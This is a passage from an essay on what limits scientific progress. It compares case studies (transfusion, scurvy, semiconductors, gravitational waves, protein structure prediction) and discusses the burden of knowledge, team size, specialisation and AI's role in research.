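*Karl Landsteiner (1868–1943)* dates routine transfusion from the introduction of citrate, not the discovery of blood groups. Wartime results suggest that doctors could do a great deal of good before they matched blood reliably. *Value of Transfusion of Blood in Treatment of the Wounded in War* (1919) summarises a Canadian series of 68 transfusions in which the destruction of red cells harmed only two patients. In a smaller series of ten, nine patients recovered and one died from red cell destruction. The surgeon took that death as proof that blood tests were necessary.

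By the late 1920s most hospitals matched donors. Landsteiner cited three large series, from New York, the Mayo Clinic and Kiel, with five deaths in 4,803 transfusions. Errors in determining blood groups caused four of them. He had deliberately chosen favourable reports, and surgery had improved too, so a comparison with the earlier 18 deaths in 48 would exaggerate the effect of matching. The causes of the later deaths are better evidence, because they show that patients still died when matching failed. A lack of understanding clearly limited how safe transfusion could be, but clotting probably did much more to limit how often doctors used it.

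### Scurvy

Scurvy makes the gums bleed, reopens old wounds and eventually kills. In 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on HMS Salisbury, divided twelve sailors with the disease into pairs to compare six remedies, as *Scurvy* describes. The pair who ate oranges and lemons improved so much that one was fit for duty after six days. Cider helped a little, while vinegar, sea water, dilute sulphuric acid and a medicinal paste did almost nothing.

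Lind had found a cure but did not know what in the fruit was responsible. He thought scurvy came from damp air that blocked perspiration. To make the juice keep, he recommended heating it for hours until it thickened into a syrup, which destroys most of its vitamin C. James Cook added to the confusion when he returned from his 1772–75 voyage without losing anyone to scurvy. He had carried several supposed remedies, including sauerkraut, which contains some vitamin C, and malt, which contains almost none.

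In 1795 the Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to its fleets, and scurvy nearly disappeared from them within a few years. Nobody isolated vitamin C for more than a century afterwards, so this success cannot have depended on knowing about it. The 48-year delay after James Lind's 1747 trial had other causes, including the price of lemons, rival remedies and the small size of the trial, which had only two men on each treatment.

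The trouble started in the 1860s, when the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from the West Indies, which British growers could provide. Limes are at least as sour as lemons, and many people thought the acid prevented scurvy. Sailors and doctors had also long treated the two fruits as interchangeable. In the 1780s Gillespie, in *Observations on the Putrid Ulcer*, had urged the navy to carry the preserved juice of "limes or lemons". He had used lime juice from a captured Dutch ship at a hospital in St Lucia and thought it hardly inferior to fresh juice.

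About 10 milligrams of vitamin C a day is enough to prevent scurvy, and an ounce of fresh lemon juice contains about 11. When the navy switched to West Indian limes, it unknowingly replaced a barely sufficient dose with a nearly useless one. Fresh lime juice had roughly a quarter of the strength, so the same ration supplied about 3 milligrams, and bottled juice contained even less.

Hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had shortened most voyages to less than the two or three months that scurvy takes to appear. Polar expeditions were the exception. Scurvy disabled many of the men on George Nares's Arctic expedition of 1875–76, including some who had drunk lime juice regularly. An official inquiry blamed Nares for sending out sledge parties without the juice. *Addenda to the Report of a Case of Scurvy* describes two men on another polar voyage who received lime juice for similar symptoms.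 One soon improved, but the other did not. The report suggests that the juice failed because the second man was too anxious about hostile natives and about his wife and children.

People could explain each failure this way because they had so many theories to choose from. In the early 1850s, the naval surgeon Alexander Armstrong kept his crew free of scurvy for more than two years in the Arctic. *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy* reports that he credited dry decks, warm clothing, sea-bathing and cheerfulness. The navy was still issuing lemon juice then.

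By 1900 some doctors doubted that juice had ever worked against scurvy. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900) calls the belief in it "an article of medical faith". According to a popular new theory, scurvy was a kind of food poisoning from tainted tinned meat. Reginald Koettlitz, the senior doctor on Robert Falcon Scott's Antarctic expedition of 1901–04, accepted this theory, and the expedition carefully inspected its tins. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* notes that the organisers worried more about scurvy than about frostbite, snow blindness or hypothermia. The men still got scurvy in 1902. They recovered on fresh seal meat, which contains a little vitamin C, but their recovery also fitted the tainted-food theory, because fresh meat is not tainted.

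Operational knowledge is easy to lose in this way. The navy knew that a procedure worked but not which of its features mattered, so it could not tell a harmless change from a dangerous one. Derex's wheel builders also passed on misleading theories, but each got a new result every half minute. A captain had to wait months for a result, which also depended on the crew's fresh food, their previous diet and the length of the voyage.

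The solution came by luck in 1907, when Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, who were studying a different disease in Norway, fed guinea pigs on grain and found that they developed scurvy. Guinea pigs, like people, cannot make their own vitamin C, but most animals can, so the same diet would not have given rats or dogs scurvy. Researchers could now compare foods in weeks without endangering a crew. In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London used animals to show how weak lime juice was against scurvy.

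Chick knew no more than Lind about the chemistry of the active substance. Albert Szent-Györgyi first extracted it in the late 1920s, without at first knowing that it was the vitamin. According to *Vitamin C fortification*, Charles King and W. A. Waugh then obtained it from lemon juice, and Norman Haworth worked out its structure. This order of events supports Spescha's emphasis on quick and accurate tests. Tests on guinea pigs exposed the mistake, and were enough to correct it, before anyone could explain it. But if people in 1860 had known that the remedy was a fragile substance unrelated to acidity, they would have had a reason to compare the two fruits before changing the ration, which would have prevented the mistake.

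### Semiconductors

Semiconductors conduct electricity better than glass but worse than copper. In 1874 Karl Ferdinand Braun found that where a metal point touches certain crystals, current passes more easily in one direction than the other. *Transistors* (2020) lists his crystal detector among the first electronic devices. It later became useful in radio, because a device that passes current mainly one way can turn a rapidly alternating signal into one a headphone can play. Listeners moved a fine wire over a crystal of lead sulphide until they found a spot that worked. The American engineer Greenleaf Pickard tested thousands of combinations of minerals and wires, and in 1906 he patented a silicon detector. Like Mittasch with his catalysts, he could find good materials without knowing why they worked.

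But nobody could design a better crystal. Samples of the same mineral from different mines, or even two spots on one crystal, could behave quite differently. Many physicists thought semiconductors were too dirty to be worth studying, and engineers mostly replaced crystal detectors with vacuum tubes, which could also amplify.

Alan Wilson provided the basic explanation in 1931. Electrons in a solid can have energies only within certain ranges, or bands, with gaps between them. Electrons in a full band cannot carry a current, because they have no free states to move into. In an insulator, the gap to the next band is too large for electrons to cross. In a semiconductor, the gap is small enough for heat to lift a few electrons across it, and impurities can supply many more.

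Tiny amounts of impurity can greatly change how many electrons in a semiconductor are free to move. A cubic centimetre of silicon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, but at room temperature only about 10¹⁰ electrons have crossed the gap. A phosphorus atom in the crystal releases one electron easily, so if one atom in a billion is phosphorus, these atoms release about 5 × 10¹³ electrons, 5,000 times as many as in pure silicon. Boron instead leaves places where an electron is missing, called holes, which behave like positive charges. Pickard's good and bad spots probably differed in impurities that no chemist of his time could have detected. Wilson's theory made impurities something engineers could use to control conduction, provided that someone could first make a clean crystal.

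Hardly anyone could do so in the 1930s, and progress on devices was modest. Wilson's 1932 explanation of why crystals pass current one way predicted the wrong direction, and better ones came only at the end of the decade. During the Second World War, radar needed detectors for very high frequencies that ordinary tubes could not handle. American laboratories, including Bell Laboratories and Purdue University, learned to purify silicon and germanium for this purpose.

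John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first transistor at Bell Laboratories in December 1947. They had tried to control the current in a semiconductor with an electric field, as their colleague William Shockley had proposed, but had seen almost no effect. Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the interior. This explanation led them to experiment on the surface, where they found that a current through one metal contact on a piece of germanium could control a larger current through another.

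Modern accounts differ on how much credit understanding and materials each deserve. *Performance Analysis of Double Perovskite-Based Solar Cells Using SCAPS-1D Simulation* (2026) describes slow, practical progress before band theory and rapid growth afterwards, but also mentions the effort to make pure crystals. *Fundamental Materials Research and the Course of Human Civilization* (2017) treats quantum theory as a prerequisite and purer materials as equally important. *Electronic Materials with Wide Band Gap* (2014) dates the breakthrough to 1950, when Gordon Teal and J. B. Little grew large, nearly perfect germanium crystals at Bell Laboratories.

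Two cases help separate these inputs. Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on a device much like Shockley's in the mid-1920s, before band theory, but no working example from that time is known. The idea alone was therefore not enough, and neither was sixteen years of band theory without good materials. In 1948 Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists working near Paris, independently made a transistor. They too knew the theory and had worked on crystals for wartime radar. That two teams succeeded within months of each other suggests that little else was needed once both inputs were in place.

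The next transistor shows more clearly what theory contributed. In January 1948 Shockley designed one on paper that had no delicate surface contacts. It had a thin layer of one type of semiconductor between two layers of the other type, and he calculated how electrons and holes would move through it. Pickard's method of trying one mineral after another is unlikely to have led to this design. Nobody could make a good one until Teal and Morgan Sparks grew suitable crystals in 1950. So understanding was probably the tighter limit before 1931 and materials afterwards, although the evidence for the second part is better.

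### Gravitational waves

Albert Einstein predicted in 1916 that accelerating masses send out ripples in space and time. An instrument first detected them on 14 September 2015, so physicists had the explanation 99 years before the observation. *Long Journey toward the Detection of Gravitational Waves* (2018) notes that Einstein doubted anyone would ever observe such weak signals.

A passing wave stretches space slightly in one direction and squeezes it in another. At its peak, the 2015 wave changed lengths by about one part in 10²¹. The detectors, known as LIGO, compare two arms that are each 4 kilometres long, so the difference came to about

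4,000 m × 10⁻²¹ = 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m,

or roughly a four-hundredth of the width of a proton. No instrument of Einstein's time came anywhere near this. Lasers, which LIGO uses to compare the arms, did not exist until 1960.

But physicists also spent decades unsure whether there was anything to detect. In 1936 Einstein and his assistant Nathan Rosen wrote a paper concluding that the waves did not exist. Their equations produced infinities, which they took to be physical but which came from their choice of coordinates. Howard Robertson noticed the mistake when he reviewed the paper for a journal, and Einstein angrily withdrew it. According to *Across the Horizon* (2025), Robertson then explained the problem to Einstein's next assistant, Leopold Infeld. Infeld told Einstein shortly before Einstein was due to give a lecture arguing that the waves did not exist. Einstein corrected the paper, but Rosen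 never accepted that the waves were real.

The question was still open in January 1957, when physicists met at Chapel Hill, North Carolina. *Gravitational-wave research as an emerging field in the Max Planck Society* (2020) quotes the physicist Peter Bergmann's opinion that it was the most important problem at the conference outside quantum theory. The main issue was whether the waves carry energy. Felix Pirani had shown how a wave would move nearby particles relative to one another, and Richard Feynman used this to argue that the waves do carry energy. If beads can slide along a rough stick, a passing wave moves them back and forth, while the forces inside the stick keep its length nearly fixed. The beads therefore rub against the stick and warm it, and the energy for that heat must come from the wave. According to *A Brief History of Gravitational Waves* (2016), this argument persuaded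 many sceptics, including Hermann Bondi, who published his own version.

The relaxation test suggests that doubt had held back experiments. Joseph Weber was in the audience, and within three weeks he and John Wheeler had written a paper on gravitational waves. Weber then built large aluminium cylinders meant to ring when a wave passed. In 1969 he announced detections that other groups could not reproduce, but *Towards detecting gravitational waves* (2021) credits him with starting the research that led to LIGO.

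Settling the question earlier would probably have started the search sooner, but it would have brought the discovery forward by much less. If Einstein had convinced everyone in 1936, someone might have built a detector like Weber's cylinder sooner, but it would also have found nothing. Theorists continued to argue after 1957 about how much energy the waves carry away. *Relativistic Lighthouses* (2014) examines the part that a pair of orbiting stars, discovered in 1974, played in the dispute. Their orbit shrinks at almost exactly the rate that Einstein's theory predicts if the system is losing energy to gravitational waves. From then on, few physicists doubted that the waves existed, but direct detection took about four more decades.

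That time went into building and paying for instruments. Rainer Weiss analysed the main sources of noise in a laser detector in 1972. The United States funded LIGO as a full project from 1994 (*The Nanohertz Gravitational Wave Astronomer*, 2021), and the total cost eventually passed a billion dollars. The first detectors ran from 2002 to 2010 and found nothing. Engineers then made them at least three times as sensitive. Because a wave's height is inversely proportional to the distance from its source, a detector three times as sensitive can reach three times as far and cover 27 times the volume of space. The improved detectors recorded a signal within days of being switched on for observation.

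Few cases are this clear, because the theory hardly changed between 2010 and 2015, while the instruments did, and success followed at once. Theory mattered more for interpreting the signal than for detecting it. The first computer program to detect it was searching for any unusual burst that reached both detectors. But physicists needed detailed solutions of Einstein's equations to tell that two black holes had merged and to estimate their masses, and they had been able to compute those solutions only since 2005.

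### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists have known since the 1960s that many proteins fold correctly by themselves, so the sequence of amino acids must contain the information that determines the shape. Working out a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Researchers therefore wanted to predict the shape from the sequence, and many expected that they would first have to understand how folding works.

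Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in the 1960s why this is hard. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 can take only three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying ten trillion of them a second would take more than 10²⁷ years. Real proteins often fold in less than a second, so they cannot find their shape by trying positions at random. Simulating the forces between the atoms is also very slow, and *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls it infeasible for structures of more than 50 amino acids.

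DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 mostly avoided the problem. It is a neural network that learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories had been filling since 1971. It also compares each protein with related ones from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close to each other. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a competition whose organisers withhold newly measured structures until everyone has submitted predictions. Its typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of an atom. The next best group's error was nearly three times as large.

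Researchers can still explain only part of how proteins fold. *How Do Proteins Fold?* (2025) describes two main models. In one, a protein can reach its final shape by many routes, like water running down the sides of a funnel. In the other, small units of the protein fold one after another in a definite order. *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* (2026) calls it a paradox that researchers can often predict a protein's final shape but not how the protein reaches it, how quickly, or when folding will go wrong.

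Researchers have also tested whether AlphaFold 2 contains a hidden explanation of folding, because it refines its prediction in steps that might have resembled the stages of real folding. Outeiral and colleagues used the steps produced by several such programs to predict whether a protein folds all at once or in stages. *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics* (2025) reports that a simple baseline did better than all of the programs, scoring 0.739 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect answers score 1.

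*Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* calls AlphaFold 2 a better simplified description of protein folding than the best physical theories. This is reasonable if a description only has to produce the right shape with little calculation. But biologists who use the program still cannot say why a protein folds as it does, so they have operational knowledge but not understanding in the sense used here.

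This matters for proteins unlike those in the archive. Some proteins switch between two shapes, and *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (2024) cites research that found that AlphaFold predicts these changes poorly. In one example, the program confidently predicted a shape that did not match the measured one but closely resembled a structure from its training data. Aeroplane designers had the same difficulty with small wind tunnels, because they could not tell from the results where those results stopped applying.

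Accurate prediction came before an explanation of folding, so it cannot have depended on one. The input that did limit it is harder to identify. The archive was essential, but other groups had the same archive and did much worse in 2020. Ahdritz, AlQuraishi and colleagues later retrained an open copy of AlphaFold 2 on 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual number, and it reached nearly the same accuracy. The archive already held about 10,000 structures in 1999, but they were less varied than the ones in this experiment, and biologists had far fewer related sequences to compare, so nobody could have built AlphaFold 2 then, even with modern computers. Still, the experiment suggests that by the 2010s the number of known structures was no longer the main limit.

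AlphaFold 2 also needed computing power, but it trained for a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors, a small system compared with those that train large language models. In 2021, after DeepMind had outlined its method, a group at the University of Washington came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy with less computing power. The network's design was therefore the most likely missing piece by 2020, along with a team that had the money and engineering skill to develop it. The design drew on what biologists understood about evolution and the geometry of proteins, but not on a theory of how proteins fold.

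### The five cases compared

| Case | Limiting input | Strength of evidence | Best rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood transfusion, 1818–1915 | Understanding of why some donors' blood harmed some patients, and then a way to stop clotting | Strong for safety, weak for how often doctors transfused | Clotting was the main obstacle throughout, and surgeons revived transfusion before they used blood groups |
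| Scurvy, 1860s–1918 | Understanding of which feature of the juice mattered | Strong for the loss of the remedy, moderate for the delay in recovering it | The missing input was a quick test, since animal experiments exposed the weak juice before anyone identified the vitamin |
| Semiconductors, 1874–1950 | Understanding until 1931, then pure materials | Moderate | Materials were the limit all along, and theory could do little without them |
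| Gravitational waves, 1916–2015 | Instruments and money | Strong | Doubts about whether the waves were real delayed the search until 1957 |
| Protein structure prediction, to 2020 | Network design and the resources to develop it, once the public archive was large enough | Strong that a theory of folding was not the limit, moderate for what was | The limit was data, because the method needed decades of measured structures and related sequences |

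## Whether there is too much for researchers to learn

A field might slow down even when the explanations it needs already exist, because there are too many for any one person to learn. Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. It differs from the problem doctors had in 1890, when nobody could explain why some blood transfusions killed patients.

### The burden of knowledge

Knowledge accumulates, but everyone is born without any, so each generation has more to learn before it can add something new. People can respond by training for longer, which leaves fewer years for research. They can also learn a smaller part of their field, but then they need colleagues who know the rest. *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (Jones, 2008) gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it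 into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who was perhaps the only person in the world who knew how.

In Jones's model, an invention requires D units of knowledge and each inventor learns K units. Each inventor covers a share K/D of what the invention requires, so a team needs D/K members, rounded up. If D is 100 and each inventor learns 50, two people are enough. If D doubles to 200 and each inventor learns 60, each covers only 30% and the team needs four. People can therefore study more than their predecessors did and still end up with narrower expertise.

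Jones looked for these effects in about 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999.

| Measure | Change | Technological categories with the same trend |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | From 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period | 36 of 36 |
| Age at first patent | Up by about 0.66 years per decade | 29 of 36 |
| Chance that a solo inventor changes field between patents | Down by about 6% per decade | 34 of 36 |

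The figures for age are the weakest. Jones had to look up birth dates on a public website. He found matches for only a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and these were not a random sample. He also counted only people whose first patent came between the ages of 25 and 35.

He then compared inventions that draw on different amounts of earlier work, which he estimated by counting the patents that each patent cited, the patents that those cited, and so on. Patents with more earlier work behind them had larger teams, and solo inventors who held such patents were less likely to change field. Larger teams cited slightly fewer patents directly, so a habit of citing more does not explain the link with team size.

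Age did not follow this pattern. In 31 of the 36 categories, inventors were on average about 29 at their first patent, whether they worked on furniture or on X-ray equipment. Jones's explanation is that fewer people enter fields that are hard to learn, so those who do face less competition and earn enough to make up for the difficulty. In his model, people get the same amount of training in every field and specialise more in harder ones. This is plausible, but Jones designed the model to fit these findings, so they are not independent evidence for it.

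Teams could also have grown for reasons unrelated to how much people must learn. Telephone calls and flights became cheaper, laboratories bought equipment that only a group could afford or operate, and scientists began naming contributors as authors when they would once have thanked them in a note.

### Soviet mathematics after 1990

The collapse of the Soviet Union made it possible to separate some of these causes. Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but their government restricted travel, foreign publication and contact with foreigners, and few Western mathematicians read Russian. Around 1990 the restrictions ended and decades of work became available abroad. Soviet mathematicians had been much stronger in some subfields, such as partial differential equations, than in others, such as abstract harmonic analysis. The amount to learn therefore jumped more in the subfields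 where they had been strong.

Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, compared the three subfields where Soviet researchers had contributed most with the three where they had contributed least. They used 133,497 papers published between 1970 and 2010, leaving out any with a Soviet author. The average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 before 1990 to 1.78 afterwards in the first group, and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the second. After adjusting for differences between subfields and years, they estimated that the release of Soviet work had increased team size by about 8%.

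Neither cheaper communication nor the need for equipment easily explains the difference, because cheaper communication should have helped mathematicians in all six subfields and theoretical mathematics needs little equipment. The gap between the two groups had also been stable for twenty years before 1990. Mathematicians in the strongly Soviet subfields began to cite Soviet work more, and the number of topics on which each of them published fell by about 7% relative to the others. The burden of knowledge predicts both larger teams and narrower specialists.

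Many Soviet mathematicians also emigrated, especially to the United States. Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with that of the Soviets became less productive and more often moved to lower-quality institutions or stopped publishing. Tougher competition for jobs might have pushed people to collaborate, but Agrawal and colleagues found the same growth in teams in journals local to Japan, where few Soviet mathematicians settled. A later version of their study, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016), also reports the effect outside the United States. The main weakness is the small number of subfields. When Agrawal and colleagues ranked all 33 instead of comparing the extremes, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

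The study is good evidence that more knowledge leads to larger teams, but larger teams do not necessarily slow progress. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he asked a Soviet colleague, Nicolai Reshetikhin, about it. Reshetikhin told him Soviet scientists had worked a great deal on such problems. Some teams may have grown because there were now more ideas worth combining. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the Soviets had greatly increased the total output of American mathematics. This does not show that progress stood still, since journals and universities have limited room and better papers may have replaced weaker ones.

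### Keeping up and changing subject

Researchers still have to keep up with new work after they finish their training. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) argue that this becomes harder when a field publishes too much. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and estimated how citation patterns vary with the number of papers a field publishes in a year.

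| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to join the 0.1% most cited | 9 years | Less than a year |
| Share of new papers that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it | 49% | 13% |

A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the work it built on. Papers that succeed in large fields do so sooner, but very few succeed. A good paper in a small field can gain readers gradually as people find it in one another's references, whereas a paper in a very large field seldom attracts much attention later if it attracts little at first.

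Chu and Evans suggest two causes. Overloaded readers make sense of a new paper by relating it to famous ones, which puts unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage. New ideas also compete with one another, so none gets enough attention to spread through the field. The limit is in absorbing results, and it affects experienced researchers as well as newcomers. Scientists who trained when their field was small still cited the most famous papers more as it grew, so the pattern cannot be due only to what they learned in training.

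The direction of cause is less certain. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider the possibility that a young field explores many approaches, settles on a productive one and grows as a result. Its most-cited papers would then stay the same because they deserve to. Field size still had an effect after they allowed for the passage of time, but they could not rule this explanation out. Citations are also an imperfect measure of importance. In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AlphaFold is not disruptive by the usual measure of disruption.

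If expertise takes so long to acquire, researchers who change subject should be at a disadvantage. *The pivot penalty in research*, by Ryan Hill, Yian Yin, Carolyn Stein and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), tested this using millions of papers and patents. It measured how much the journals a paper cites differ from those its author had cited in the previous three years. Papers closest to their authors' earlier work had a 7.4% chance of being among the most-cited 5% in their field, compared with 2.2% for those furthest from it. This pivot penalty has grown over the past five decades, as one would expect if there is more to learn in each field.

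People may change subject because their research is going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore studied researchers who had an outside reason to move, for example because a journal retracted a paper they had relied on or the COVID-19 pandemic drew them into a new subject. The penalty appeared for these researchers too, but it may partly reflect a lack of reputation in the new field. A reviewer's report on the study, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), raises other possible explanations, including changes in what journals prefer and rewards that take longer to arrive.

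### Facts that nobody had connected

Specialisation can also leave two useful facts in separate literatures. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found such a case while reading medical papers. People with Raynaud's syndrome have attacks in which the blood vessels in their fingers and toes narrow sharply, often in the cold. One group of papers reported that these patients tended to have thick blood and platelets that clump easily. Another reported that fish oil makes blood less thick and platelets less likely to clump. The two groups rarely cited each other, and Swanson found no article that suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil.

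Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues published a trial of fish oil for Raynaud's in 1989. Among patients with no underlying disease, cold exposure no longer set off an attack in five of eleven who took fish oil, compared with one of nine who took olive oil. Fish oil did not help patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease. The trial was too small to establish a treatment, but Swanson's idea had been worth testing, and he had needed no new data or instruments to arrive at it. He had no medical training either, so the field had lacked someone who would read both sets of papers and compare them.

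This is the most favourable test of whether the literature contains unused pieces of knowledge, because Swanson described the connection before anyone tested it. But a million papers make about 500 billion pairs, and finding the good ones takes either many inexpensive tests or enough understanding to guess which pairs are promising. Swanson had reason to expect fish oil to work because both groups of papers described the same features of the blood.

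Jamshid Sourati and James Evans studied the same problem on a larger scale in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023). Earlier programs had predicted discoveries from the text of papers, for example by finding materials described in similar terms to those known to turn heat into electricity. Sourati and Evans added information about who wrote each paper. Their program took random walks through a network that linked each paper to its authors and to the materials and properties it mentioned. If walks often led from a material to a property, some scientist probably knew about both or had colleagues who did. Including the authors improved predictions of future discoveries by up to 400%.

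This fits the burden of knowledge well, because it suggests that a discovery depends on whether someone is in a position to make it. But a program can also score well by predicting which subjects scientists will choose to study, and a promising material that nobody studies counts as a failed prediction. Sourati and Evans also reversed the method, searching for combinations that looked scientifically plausible but no group of experts was likely to think of. They judged many of these by theoretical calculation, which is weaker evidence than a laboratory test. If such proposals regularly succeed in the laboratory, that will show much more directly how many discoveries researchers miss because of how expertise is divided.

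### Other reasons research may be getting harder

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, measures how much growth the United States gets from its research. They define research productivity as the rate of growth divided by the number of researchers, which they estimate from spending. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2018), they found that research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in that time to keep incomes growing at the same rate. They found similar declines in particular industries. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

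These figures depend on measuring progress in percentages. Each doubling adds more transistors than all the earlier doublings combined, so each researcher now adds far more transistors than a researcher did in 1971. Percentages still make sense for economic growth, which people usually measure that way.

The decline could come from the burden of knowledge, or researchers may simply have found the easiest ideas first. Jones's model shows why figures for growth cannot distinguish these explanations. Leaving aside competition between inventors, each one's output of ideas is proportional to

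X^a × b^β,

where X is the level of technology and b is the share of the relevant knowledge that the inventor covers. The exponent a is negative if the easy ideas are running out and positive if earlier discoveries make new ones easier. β measures how much an inventor loses by being narrow. If b shrinks in proportion to X^(−s) as technology advances, output becomes proportional to X^(a − βs). Growth figures reveal only the combined exponent, a − βs. If it is −1, easy ideas may be running out (a = −1) with no cost from specialisation, or specialisation may account for the whole decline (a = 0 and βs = 1).

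Changes in how researchers train and work are more informative. A shortage of easy ideas would lower output, but it would not by itself explain why inventors start later and know less outside their speciality. As Jones argues, people who study more should gain broader knowledge unless the amount to know is growing faster. The Soviet study supports him, but less clearly than it seems to, because the Soviets had already solved some problems that Western mathematicians might otherwise have worked on. The same event therefore left both fewer easy problems and more to learn.

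Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that easy ideas are running out, because new fields such as genetics and computer science keep producing fresh ones. They put more weight on incentives. Universities reward researchers for publishing many papers, which encourages safe work on familiar subjects. The physicist Peter Higgs said he would not be productive enough to get an academic job today. These incentives could explain much of what Chu and Evans found, and perhaps part of the pivot penalty. They don't explain Jones's results well, since teams also grew among inventors at companies, which do not promote people for publishing papers.

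Regulation can lower research productivity in medicine and farming by making drugs and pesticides more expensive to develop. But research productivity also fell sharply in computer chips, where no government agency has to approve a denser chip. Regulation may therefore add to the decline in some fields without explaining why it is so widespread.

Jones suggests that a scientific revolution could suddenly reduce the amount researchers have to learn by replacing a complicated body of knowledge with a simpler one. Physics in the 1920s comes close to this, because quantum mechanics made much of what older physicists knew less useful. Jones and Bruce Weinberg reported in 2011 that the share of Nobel-winning physics work done by people aged 30 or under peaked at 31% in 1923 and then declined. New and relatively easy problems also attracted young physicists, but older physicists could work on those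 problems too.

A scientific revolution may not greatly reduce what researchers have to learn. A reader replying to *against the burden of knowledge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that people still study Newton's mechanics because it is a very good approximation to Einstein's. Anyone who proposes a new theory must also master the current one to show why the new one is better.

### Whether AI lightens the burden

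Jones suggested in 2025 that AI might overcome the limits of specialisation because one system can draw on knowledge from many fields. If so, people who use it should be able to work in smaller teams, start earlier or change subject more easily. The large studies published so far mostly measure other outcomes.

In January 2026 James Evans and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of 41 million papers. According to FQxI's *Risky Business*, scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who did not and advanced faster in their careers, but AI favoured established fields over new ones. The study covers several decades and includes older kinds of machine learning as well as language models. AI may not have caused all of the difference in output, because ambitious scientists may have been quicker to adopt it. If AI mostly helps people produce more work on familiar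 subjects, it will add to the crowding that Chu and Evans describe without making it easier to enter a new field.

Some evidence points in the other direction. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 that researchers who used language models wrote more papers and cited more varied earlier work. This might mean that the models help people find useful research outside their speciality, but a citation does not show that the author understood the work or even read it.

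Finding a fact from another field is also easier than judging whether someone has used it correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor count more than 600 papers, in 30 scientific fields, with errors that came from using machine learning. Most of the errors were made before language models were common. They think it takes much less skill to run a machine-learning tool than to recognise when it has gone wrong. A biologist who relies on such a tool may avoid years of training in statistics, but will need a statistician to check the result.

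## What large samples of discoveries, patents and drugs show

The burden of knowledge slows a field only if knowing more helps people find more. Single cases cannot show how often knowing more helps, because a historian can pick cases that support either side. Large collections of discoveries, patents and drug projects make such selection harder, although they have gaps.

### Discoveries and the tools behind them

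Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, collected all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in science from 1901 to 2022, and 228 other major discoveries from seven books that list the greatest scientists in history. He checked the main publication behind each discovery for whether the scientists had observed something, run an experiment, tested a hypothesis or used a "sophisticated" method or instrument, meaning one that extends what people can sense or work out. Of the 761 discoveries, 94% involved observation, 81% hypothesis testing and 75% experiments. Every Nobel discovery used a sophisticated method or instrument.

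In his book *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026), Krauss goes further and claims that each discovery relied on a new method or tool. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (2025) extends the claim to the origins of more than 350 fields. The physicist Freeman Dyson (2012) had similarly credited four new tools with creating four new sciences, and his examples include the X-ray pictures that led to the structure of DNA.

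The delay between a new tool and the discoveries made with it also seems to be shrinking. Krauss puts the average at 30 years in the nineteenth century, 21 in the first half of the twentieth, 10 in the second half and 6 most recently. According to a summary of his work by the careers site AcademicJobs, 51% of discoveries since 1975 came within four years of the tool. By the lag test, this suggests that people who have the right instrument rarely take long to come up with an idea.

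As with the discovery of Neptune, however, the delay depends on where one starts counting. Max von Laue discovered X-ray diffraction in 1912, 41 years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953. The delay is one year if counted from the much sharper picture that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling took in 1952. Recent tools are also easy to find in any modern paper. If a paper uses ten methods, and each has a one in five chance of being less than four years old, the chance that at least one is that new is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, whether or not the new methods mattered to the discovery. To show that new tools set discoveries apart, Krauss would have to compare them with ordinary papers from the same fields and years.

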